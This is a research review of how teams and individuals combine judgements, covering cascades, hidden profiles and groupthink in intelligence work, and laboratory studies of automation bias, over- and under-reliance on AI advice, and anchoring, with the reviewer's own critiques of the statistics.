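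The accuracy of a group's average depends largely on who changes their mind. Suppose the true figure is 100 and three people say 100, 110 and 150, an average of 120. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, their estimates become 110, 115 and 135, which are closer together but still average 120. If the middle person still moves halfway, but the most accurate person moves only a fifth of the way and the least accurate moves four-fifths, the average falls to 115. If the most accurate person moves four-fifths of the way and the least accurate only a fifth, it rises to 125.

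Becker and colleagues found that accurate people tended to revise their estimates less, which explains the improvement in their equal groups. Lorenz and colleagues had only twelve people in each group, so they might have missed a small improvement of this kind. Their finding that people can become more confident without becoming more accurate still matters for any team that treats agreement as evidence.

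### Deferring to the confident or the senior

Deference makes sense when one member is better than the others and they know who it is. Suppose one of five analysts is right 90 per cent of the time, the other four are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Following the best analyst gives 90 per cent accuracy. A simple majority vote gives 89 per cent without anyone needing to know who the best analyst is. If the team picks the right person only half the time, deference gives 80 per cent. If the team knows everyone's accuracy, the ideal rule is to follow the best analyst unless all four colleagues disagree, but this raises accuracy only slightly, to 92 per cent.

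Teams often use confidence as a guide to whose judgement to trust. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, cites a study in which more confident members had more influence on their group's answers to general-knowledge questions. This helps only if the confident members are right more often. Hastie also reports that in controlled comparisons, groups usually perform between their median member and their best one, and closer to the median. If groups could reliably recognise their best member, they would do better.

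Rank is an even less certain guide. A senior analyst may well know more, but she can also affect her colleagues' careers, so they have a reason to agree with her whatever they think. One intelligence officer, Christopher Ventura, told a seminar that he puts a problem to his team without first giving his own opinion, because it might bias them. *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community* (Ferringer, 2024) presents this as practical advice. It is one leader's experience and not a test, but there is a good theoretical reason for the practice.

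### Following those who spoke first

Suppose a ship is equally likely to carry weapons parts or pumps. Several analysts announce their verdicts in turn, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The first says "weapons parts" and the second agrees. The third analyst's evidence points to pumps, but she reasons that two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so she says "weapons parts" too. The fourth learns nothing from her verdict, since she would have said the same whatever her evidence was. He and everyone after him therefore follow the same reasoning and say "weapons parts", whatever their own evidence.

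This is an information cascade. Each person behaves sensibly, yet the group stops learning once the first two verdicts agree. The first two analysts are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two speakers start afresh (assuming that an analyst faced with a tie follows her own evidence). A long line of speakers therefore ends up right in 49/(49 + 9), or 84 per cent, of cases. Five independent voters do about as well as fifty analysts speaking in turn, though fifty people in agreement look far more convincing than five.

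Collins also describes reputational cascades, in which people keep their doubts to themselves because they fear for their standing. Writing down verdicts before anyone speaks prevents an information cascade, because each verdict then reflects its author's own evidence, but people worried about their reputation may also need to write anonymously.

Real people probably start fewer information cascades than this model predicts, because they tend to underweight advice. The third analyst might well stick to her own view. That may make her verdict less accurate, but it gives later speakers new evidence.

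### Discussing what everyone already knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that groups often fail to use the different things their members know, even though pooling that knowledge is the usual argument for holding a meeting. Their participants read partial descriptions of candidates in a simulated political caucus and then discussed whom to choose. The discussions tended to cover facts everybody already had and facts that supported members' existing preferences.

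Researchers now study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member's own facts point to the wrong answer and only the combined facts point to the right one. Suppose a navy can search one of two ships. All three of its analysts know the same three facts against ship B. Six other facts, equally strong, count against ship A, but each analyst knows only two of them, which the others don't know. Every analyst therefore sees three facts against B and two against A, and recommends searching B. Together they have six facts against A and three against B, so A is the better ship to search.

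Discussion may not reveal this. If each analyst has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know will come up 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one of them knows. On average, the team will hear 2.0 facts against B and 1.8 against A, even if nobody favours facts that support her own recommendation. Mentioning a fact may not be enough either. Hastie describes an analysis of group discussions in which people tended to agree with shared information and comment further on it, but responded less to unshared information and often changed the subject.

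Splitting information among group members can greatly reduce their chance of choosing the best option. Collins reports a study in which groups chose the best candidate for student government president 83 per cent of the time when every member had all the information. They rarely did so when the information was split so that each member's share favoured a worse candidate, an arrangement called a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members had all the information.

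*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, reviewed 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Teams that shared more information performed better on every type of task and measure in the review. But teams shared less when their members differed more or knew different things, which is when sharing can help most. They shared more when discussions were structured or cooperative, or when the task had a demonstrably correct answer.

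Reimer and Hoffrage object to how these experiments define a correct decision. The experiments usually count every point equally and treat the candidate with the most points in his favour as the best, so a group that ignores some of the facts can only do worse. Outside the laboratory, one fact may be worth more than ten others. In their own simulations, how much information members shared made little difference, but which information they shared mattered a great deal. In a setting with a few very good cues, the best-cue strategy was 31 per cent accurate, slightly below chance, when three of the four members had only the ten least reliable cues, compared with 73 per cent when the three had the ten most reliable. Those committees voted without talking, so the simulations cannot show whether discussion would have helped. They suggest that a team should worry less about covering every fact and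 more about whether only one person knows the most important one.

### Polarisation and groupthink

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, their views tend to become more extreme in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. Hastie gives the example of liberals who become more liberal after discussing affirmative action, and conservatives who become more conservative. Researchers have also studied the related question of whether groups take more risks than individuals. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* describes five decades of mixed findings, but its analysis of 126 effects from 33 articles found an overall tendency towards more risk.

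A group can be right to make a more extreme factual judgement than its members made individually. If three analysts start from even odds and each reaches 70 per cent using independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 93 per cent, so a team that reported the average of 70 would be too cautious. If all three relied on the same photograph, 70 would be right. Hastie finds little evidence that groups polarise when their goal is an accurate estimate, and notes that nearly all demonstrations of polarisation concern attitudes or values. Groups with diverse views usually become less extreme after discussion.

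The evidence that groups are overconfident is also weaker than their reputation suggests. Collins cites a study in which groups gave narrower ranges than individuals but were also more accurate, so they were about as overconfident. Hastie knew of no published study that clearly showed groups to be worse. In one often-cited experiment, student groups were more confident than individuals in both their right and wrong answers. But the groups were also right more often, and they were answering the questions for the second time.

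In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis made the best-known case against group decision-making. He studied American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He blamed what he called groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group conform too readily to a dominant leader's preferred course. Studying failures can suggest a cause, but it cannot show how often close-knit groups with strong leaders decide well.

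Hastie reports that when researchers created the conditions that were supposed to cause groupthink, they did not consistently find the effects Janis described. He still considers it indisputable that too much conformity to a powerful leader can damage judgement. This claim is much weaker than Janis's theory, which tried to specify when groupthink occurs and what its symptoms are. Assigning someone to argue the other side has not consistently improved decisions, but groups seem less prone to conformity when several members sincerely disagree.

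The term "groupthink" is also easy to apply too widely. In 2004 a US Senate committee blamed groupthink for the mistaken judgement that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programmes. The political scientist Robert Jervis replied that this was wrong if taken literally, because individuals had done much of the work and the groups involved were large and kept changing. He thought the committee meant a general pressure to conform, in which each person became more confident because everyone else held the same view. That sounds more like a cascade across a whole community than a close-knit team obeying its leader. If so, changing how a single team runs its meetings would not have solved the problem.

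### Intelligence teams

Several features of intelligence work make these problems harder. Hastie points out that analysts usually receive information through collectors, so they can't easily check it at the source. Adversaries try to deceive them, and a false report that reaches every member of a team can create a hidden profile. Feedback is rare, so it is hard to tell whose judgement deserves more weight. Knowledge is also divided among specialists. Assessing whether Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, for example, involved regional experts, satellite image technicians and nuclear scientists.

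Hastie's main recommendation is to separate the stages of group work. Members should search for information independently, then pool it, and only then try to agree. If they propose answers while they are still searching, the first answer can shape what they notice. Once someone has suggested that some aluminium tubes are for enriching uranium, for example, colleagues more readily think of other evidence about nuclear weapons than of ordinary rockets. Groups can keep the stages apart by using the nominal group technique, in which members alternate between working alone and taking turns to share. In a study of horse-race predictions, groups that used it did about as well as their best member. This is promising, but the result may not carry over to situations where people try to mislead the forecasters.

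Hastie also thinks that most teams are too large and not diverse enough, and suggests about five members for a typical analysis. By diversity he mainly means differences in task-relevant knowledge, skills and opinions. Differences in age, race or gender may come with these, but one review he cites concluded that they also increase conflict and make communication harder. Members need to know who is expert in what, since assigning and announcing these roles makes teams more likely to solve hidden profiles. Hastie accepts that the best individual often beats the group in laboratory comparisons, but many intelligence tasks are too big for one person, so it is more useful to ask how to run the team.

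Ferringer describes how the psychologists Richard Hackman and Anita Woolley studied intelligence professionals in Project Looking Glass, a simulation that the CIA created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. "Red teams" of scientists and engineers planned terrorist attacks, and "blue teams" of intelligence and law enforcement officers from different agencies tried to work out the plans. The red teams found out what each member knew and built on it, while the blue teams looked for help outside. Two of the blue teams sent more than 150 requests for information in a week, and one kept a spreadsheet of over 20 pages to track its requests but hardly discussed what the answers meant. An observer noticed that nobody was asking one member with extensive relevant knowledge for his opinion. When a computer scientist offered her view of the terrorists' cyber tactics, a colleague told her to leave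 the matter to the others.

These teams had the expertise they needed and did not use it, much like the groups in hidden-profile experiments. Woolley attributes this partly to the task, because planning one attack gives a team a clear goal while defending against every possible attack does not. But the red teams also came from different professions and had spent a day immersing themselves in a shared identity, so the exercise cannot separate these causes. Ferringer also cites research in which, on tasks that required coordination, members' average skill at reading other people predicted performance better than their average ability. Choosing analysts on that basis would be risky for work that depends on rare technical knowledge.

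Even a team that shares everything it knows may have biases in common. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments with groups on biases that can make foreign policy more aggressive: taking bigger risks when facing a loss, assuming that harmful acts were intentional, and thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Groups were as susceptible to all three as individuals were. Neither having a leader nor deciding as equals significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

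This is to be expected under majority voting, since a vote cannot cancel an error that most voters share. According to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), groups may even take more risks than individuals when facing a loss. Kertzer suggested there that group deliberation would be unlikely to curb such risk-taking in a case like Russia's war in Ukraine. That is plausible, but the experiments used online groups, whose members did not have to live with a war or answer for it. The experiments also tested only whether groups reduce bias. A committee might still have known things about Ukraine's army that Vladimir Putin did not, if its members were willing to share what they knew.

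## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance

Experimenters can treat a person with a decision aid as a two-member team and measure whether the pair is more accurate than the person alone. They can also measure how often the person accepts advice that the experimenter knows to be wrong. The two measures can give very different results, as they did in the best-known early experiment.

### A simulated flight

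In *Automation*, Skitka describes a simulated flight task from her work with the psychologists Mosier and Burdick in the late 1990s. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. On 100 occasions they had to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, gave wrong instructions for six others and handled the other 88 correctly. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

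Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet they handled more events correctly overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68.

| Type of event | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
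| The aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Both results hold because the aid was usually right. Students with the aid gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 routine events and lost about six on the other twelve, for a net gain of about five. (The 6.0 in the table comes from subtracting the published averages. It is a perfect score, presumably because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow.) If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 of the 100 events. That figure is rough because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as a success but required the correct response to a routine one.

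Students with the aid probably missed events because they checked the gauges less. Overload alone cannot explain the misses, since both groups had the same joystick, gauges and map to attend to, and students without the aid noticed nearly everything. Those with the aid did not think it was infallible, estimating on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

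The students could have avoided every commission error by looking at another part of the screen, so the experiment is unusually clear evidence of automation bias. But the task is unlike most intelligence work, because an analyst who doubts an AI system's reading of a photograph has no always-accurate gauge to check.

### Agreeing with advice and following it

Without such a gauge, it is harder to tell whether advice has changed someone's answer. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI system or from other people, and half of the predictions were right. On average, participants' answers matched 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude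 that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more often when it was useful.

The figures don't support that conclusion, because people can agree with advice without being influenced by it. The study's baseline is an earlier group who judged faces without guidance and were right 67 per cent of the time. People with that accuracy would match about 27 of the right predictions and 13 of the wrong ones without reading them. With guidance, participants matched between three and four more of the right predictions and about four more of the wrong ones. They seem to have followed good and bad guidance to about the same extent, and their accuracy was 66 per cent, almost the same as the unguided group's.

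Participants' reports of their own behaviour are consistent with this. Those who said they had always used the guidance matched 20.1 wrong predictions, compared with 14.0 for those who said they had ignored it. Both groups matched 29.6 right predictions. Participants chose how much to use the guidance, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Answers matched 48.4 of 80 predictions when these were attributed to AI and 46.9 when they were attributed to humans, which was not a significant difference.

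People may respond differently when a system's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people without medical training read lists of symptoms and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, which the instructions described as very rare in Europe. Each participant used two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other trained mostly on dengue cases. The experimenters selected the cases so that each system was right in 30 out of 60.

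When participants were wrong at first and the system was right, they adopted its answer 55 per cent of the time with the balanced system but only 12 per cent with the one that favoured dengue. When they were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 58 per cent of the time with the balanced system and 75 per cent with the one that favoured dengue. The system that favoured dengue therefore mainly caused under-reliance, probably because participants noticed that it kept suggesting a rare disease.

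Even so, the skewed training doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold after seeing the advice. As they worked through the cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice. People can reject most of a system's suggestions and still gradually come to favour its answer if nearly all its suggestions are the same.

The paper treats this drift as a growing neglect of base rates, but that is hard to establish. Before any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as the base rates suggest they should. Anchoring on a repeated answer might also produce the drift. The invented cases came from a dataset with equal numbers of all three diseases, so a participant who relied heavily on real-world base rates would not necessarily have scored better.

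### Too little weight on good advice

In all these experiments except Skitka's, the advice was wrong at least half the time. When advice is more accurate than that, people often use it too little. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's answer, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. They left 78.6 per cent of their estimates unchanged. If an estimate counts as correct when it is on the right side of 50 per cent, their accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent before the advice to 66.2 per cent after it. The system was right 76.3 per cent of the time, so always adopting its answer would have improved their accuracy by more than three times as much.

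How far participants moved their estimates depended on where they started, but not in the way Bayes' rule implies. The system classified as "over 21" 82.5 per cent of the people who were over 21 and 30 per cent of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participant's, an "over 21" recommendation should raise an estimate of 45 per cent to 69 per cent, and one of 70 per cent to 87 per cent. People who started between 40 and 50 per cent moved up by only about 8 points, and those who started above 62 per cent barely moved on average, apparently treating the system's agreement as no new information.

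People who had been almost certain of the opposite moved much further. Among those who started at 10 per cent or below, the average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent, whereas the rule gives about 7. This may have been more reasonable than it looks, since people who are right 62 per cent of the time should rarely be that certain to begin with. Both judged the same photograph, so their errors probably overlapped, and the correct movements would be somewhat smaller than the rule gives.

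Kovach and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists assessed X-rays with AI assistance. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, which Agarwal and colleagues called automation neglect. In the model that best fitted their estimates, the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both had examined the same X-ray. By giving the AI too little weight, they may therefore have offset some double counting of the shared evidence.

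A more recent experiment with doctors found a larger benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

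The title stresses false reliance, but under-reliance cost these doctors more correct answers. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, which happened 171 times, the doctor failed to reach the right answer in 61 cases. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, which happened 48 times, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17. The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting every answer. (In a clinic, of course, 17 new mistakes might do more harm than 61 missed corrections.)

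| Experiment | People alone | People with the aid | The aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Kovach and colleagues, ages | 62% | 66% | 76% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 71% | 83% | 88% |

Doctors' choices were strongly associated with whether they thought the model's citations supported its answer. When the model was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought at least one citation supported it, and 34 per cent if they thought none did. When the model was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The second comparison rests on few cases. The experimenters also did not assign supportive citations at random, and doctors already persuaded by the model's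 answer may have read its citations more generously.

Schoenegger and colleagues found that people also made more accurate forecasts with language-model assistants, including one deliberately set up to be overconfident and to ignore base rates. But the benefit depends on the task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial of 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which using AI lowered the quality of judgement by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the system's abilities.

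### Language models that argue for their answers

Most of the aids in these experiments gave an instruction or a label. A language model can also answer objections, which might help people find its mistakes or might persuade them to abandon correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. Students answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with the model, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, whether true or false.

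The first four conversations gave the model a track record of always arguing for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence, and the model was right about half the time. In the third experiment, it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model was always wrong. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer.

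| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (low confidence) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (low confidence) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third (high confidence) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third (high confidence) | No | 38% | 48% |

When students saw the correct answers, they learned to rely less on a model that gave bad advice, though in the first experiment most still followed it after four consecutive errors. When they didn't see the answers, the model's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. Students trusted the model from the start and lost trust only when they saw it fail, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and become more trusting. Intelligence analysts seldom learn the right answer, so their situation is closer to that of the students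 who got no feedback.

Students had some ability to recognise a false argument. In the first two experiments, the first conversation covered questions on which they felt confident. When the model disagreed with them in that conversation, it persuaded them 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the low-confidence questions at the end, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

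In the third experiment, a conversation persuaded students 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a one-line message stating which answer was correct. In a fourth experiment, students followed language models 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. Pearson and colleagues found no such gap when they attached the labels "AI" and "human" to equally accurate predictions. Students in the fourth experiment may therefore have followed the models more because of how the models argued than because they were machines.

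These percentages are not estimates of everyday over-reliance, because ordinary assistants are not designed to mislead users and few are wrong every time. The questions were also so hard that students scored about 49 per cent on their own, roughly what they would get by guessing. These experiments and the one with dermatologists appeared in 2026 but used models from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but this does not show whether users will catch the mistakes that remain.

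### Conditions that raise or lower over-reliance

How much people rely on an aid should depend on its accuracy, but often they don't know how accurate it is, or don't act on that knowledge. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants the system's accuracy and how often it was right about people over and under 21. These participants revised their estimates in much the same way as the rest. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked ten emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The experimenters had prepared the figures by hand. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how the workers treated the remaining seven.

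Beck and colleagues also tested whether people reject advice less often when rejecting it takes more effort. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. Those with the extra work accepted more wrong figures, as the effort explanation of over-reliance predicts. But they also rejected fewer right ones, possibly because looking for the correct figure showed them that the suggested one was right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66, though the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The abstract mentions only the increase in accepted errors, which gives a misleading impression of the overall effect.

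Entering a correction adds to the effort of rejecting advice, not of checking it. The experiment did not vary the effort of checking directly, but the types of error give some indication of its effect. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. Some may have tried to check these and failed, since on average workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones. For an analyst, a wrong date on a photograph would be easier to catch than a flawed inference from correct dates.

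The evidence on workload is weaker. None of these experiments varied how many tasks people handled at once. The emissions experiment gave half its workers extra work, but only when they rejected a figure. Skitka's students did several tasks at once, but those who found the work easy made more commission errors, which we would not expect if overload caused the errors. Workers in the emissions experiment who spent longer on the task accepted fewer wrong figures and rejected more right ones. Spending longer may have made them more careful, or workers who were already suspicious of the figures may have taken longer.

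Attitudes to AI seem to matter, at least when the AI is poor. In the emissions experiment, workers who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Pearson and colleagues found that people with fewer negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones when the guidance supposedly came from AI. But four of the last seven emissions figures and half the guidance about faces were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to reject the advice. Pearson and colleagues cite another study in which people matched faces much better with an automated system's help, especially if they thought well of it. Choosing sceptical analysts would therefore be a good policy when the system is bad, but might be a poor one when it is good.

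A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the emissions experiment, but it was only 75 pence and went only to the top tenth of workers, so a lack of motivation could still explain some over-reliance among online participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks suited to their work, and the studies that did find the bias in such experts had much weaker evidence for it. These experts had more reason to care about the answer than online workers, but they also knew more, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of motivation and knowledge.

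People who are confident in an answer are harder to persuade, whether or not the answer is right. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, each additional ten points of initial confidence reduced the odds that a student would adopt the model's answer by about a quarter, so confident students resisted good advice as well as bad. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* cites a study in which people who overestimated their own ability relied on AI too little. Confidence therefore improves people's reliance on AI only to the extent that it matches their accuracy. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were right about half the time but reported an average confidence of 64 per cent.

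## Laboratory experiments on anchoring

In the classic anchoring experiment, two groups see different numbers that are irrelevant to the question and then estimate the same quantity. Tversky and Kahneman rigged their wheel of fortune so that the two groups saw numbers 55 points apart, and the groups' median estimates differed by 20 points. The pull was therefore 0.36 (20 divided by 55), when it should have been zero.

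This reasoning only works if participants know that the number is irrelevant. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of asking people whether Elvis Presley died before or after age 45 (or 75), and then how old he was when he died. Participants may reasonably take the number as a hint. The number may also affect participants only if they think about it. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, an online discussion, mentions a study of numbers that people saw in passing, and a much larger replication that found no effect.

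AI advice usually carries information, so people who move towards it may be learning from it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, people's answers to questions with a correct answer converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to the correct one. To show that AI advice causes anchoring, an experiment has to show that people moved further towards the advice than it justified.

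### Pathologists and an AI's cell counts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 trained experts: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images but with substantial errors on the rest. The experts' average error fell from 14.4 percentage points when they worked alone to 12.0 with the AI.

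To measure the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression to all 560 pairs of judgements:

second estimate = constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The regression separates the two influences by comparing cases that differ in only one. For example, an expert might first put two images at 30 per cent, while the AI puts one at 50 and the other at 70. The first estimates are the same, so they cannot explain why the second estimates differ. A coefficient of 0.44 means that, on average, the 20 extra points from the AI go with 8.8 extra points in the expert's second estimate. The model also accounts for some experts generally giving higher estimates than others.

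However, some of this apparent pull could occur even if the experts had never seen the AI's numbers. Suppose an image contains 40 per cent tumour cells, the expert first says 20, and the AI's estimate is 40. Two weeks later, she might well say 35 because her first estimate was unusually low. In the regression, that change would look like the AI's influence. If each look had its own random error, as large as the AI's, the AI's coefficient could be almost one half even if nobody had seen its estimates. Experts probably repeat many of their errors on the same image, so the real distortion should be smaller. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have measured it, but the experiment didn't include one.

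Even if the AI did have a weight of 0.44, that would not show that experts relied on it too much. The AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. When two sources are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is around one half.

Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, but also that they could not fully ignore bad advice, which Rosbach and colleagues take as evidence of anchoring. But a second look alone would produce some of the difference between the weights, because it tends to move an unusually bad first estimate closer to the truth, where the AI's better estimates usually lie.

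Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of each expert's reliance on the AI also rose significantly. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring when people have less capacity to think. The shift may instead have been reasonable, because people should give advice more weight when their own estimates get worse, and experts working alone were less accurate under the countdown, with an average error of 15.3 points compared with 13.6 without it.

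Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent tumour cells as the true figure, because a sample needs that percentage for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 judgements with AI, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to agree with a wrong AI estimate. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to agree with a right one. By this measure, following the AI produced more new wrong answers than new right ones, even though the average error fell.

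The 7 per cent is also a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among cases where this error was possible. But some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without AI, because an expert's estimate can cross the threshold by chance, for example by moving from 27 per cent one day to 23 the next. Of the 38 changes, 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but 19 cases in each group are too few to support a firm conclusion.

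Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their first estimates. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but confidence may not have caused the reliance. Seeing that their estimates matched the AI's may have made them more confident.

### Anchoring or sensible deference?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring on AI advice with a modified version of Bayes' rule:

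new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the person's evidence × (likelihood ratio of the AI's answer)^β

When β is 1, this is the ordinary rule. A person whose β is above 1 gives the AI's answer more weight than it deserves. (The full model also allows errors in the weights on the other two terms.) Suppose an AI is right 85 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If the odds start even and a person's own evidence favours the opposite answer by 10 to 1, she should keep her own answer. With a β of 2, she treats the AI's answer as evidence of about 32 to 1 and follows it.

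Rastogi and colleagues used agreement with the AI as an indirect measure of β, and tested whether people agreed less when they had more time. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate, and 15 practice cases confirmed this. For the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's right predictions, so only 58 per cent of the predictions the workers saw were right. Workers disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The researchers concluded that people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it.

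Collins objects that this process and sensible deference could both produce the same pattern of disagreement with the AI. A worker might decide to follow a reliable system unless she finds a good reason not to, and she will find more such reasons in 25 seconds than in 10. He also notes that the effect of time was barely significant. The 95 per cent interval was 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per additional second.

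The formula shows how serious the first objection is. A worker who believes the AI is 85 per cent accurate, and weighs its answer correctly, gives that answer a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A worker who believes the AI is about 70 per cent accurate, and has a β of 2, gives it a likelihood ratio of 2.4 squared, which is also 5.7, so the two will make the same choices. The AI was 70.8 per cent accurate on the data from which the practice cases came, so the workers' behaviour could equally reflect a bias or their trust in what the researchers had told them.

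In a second experiment, with 479 workers, the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so the workers had useful information that it lacked. Some workers had no AI. The others had an average of 17.5 seconds per case, divided among the cases in different ways. The table shows the percentage of right answers overall and in cases where the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low.

| Condition | All cases | AI wrong and unsure |
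|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9 | 61.8 |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5 | 36.4 |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1 | 36.2 |
| AI, 25 seconds when it was unsure, otherwise 10 | 61.0 | 37.5 |
| As above, and workers saw whether the AI was sure | 61.9 | 43.8 |

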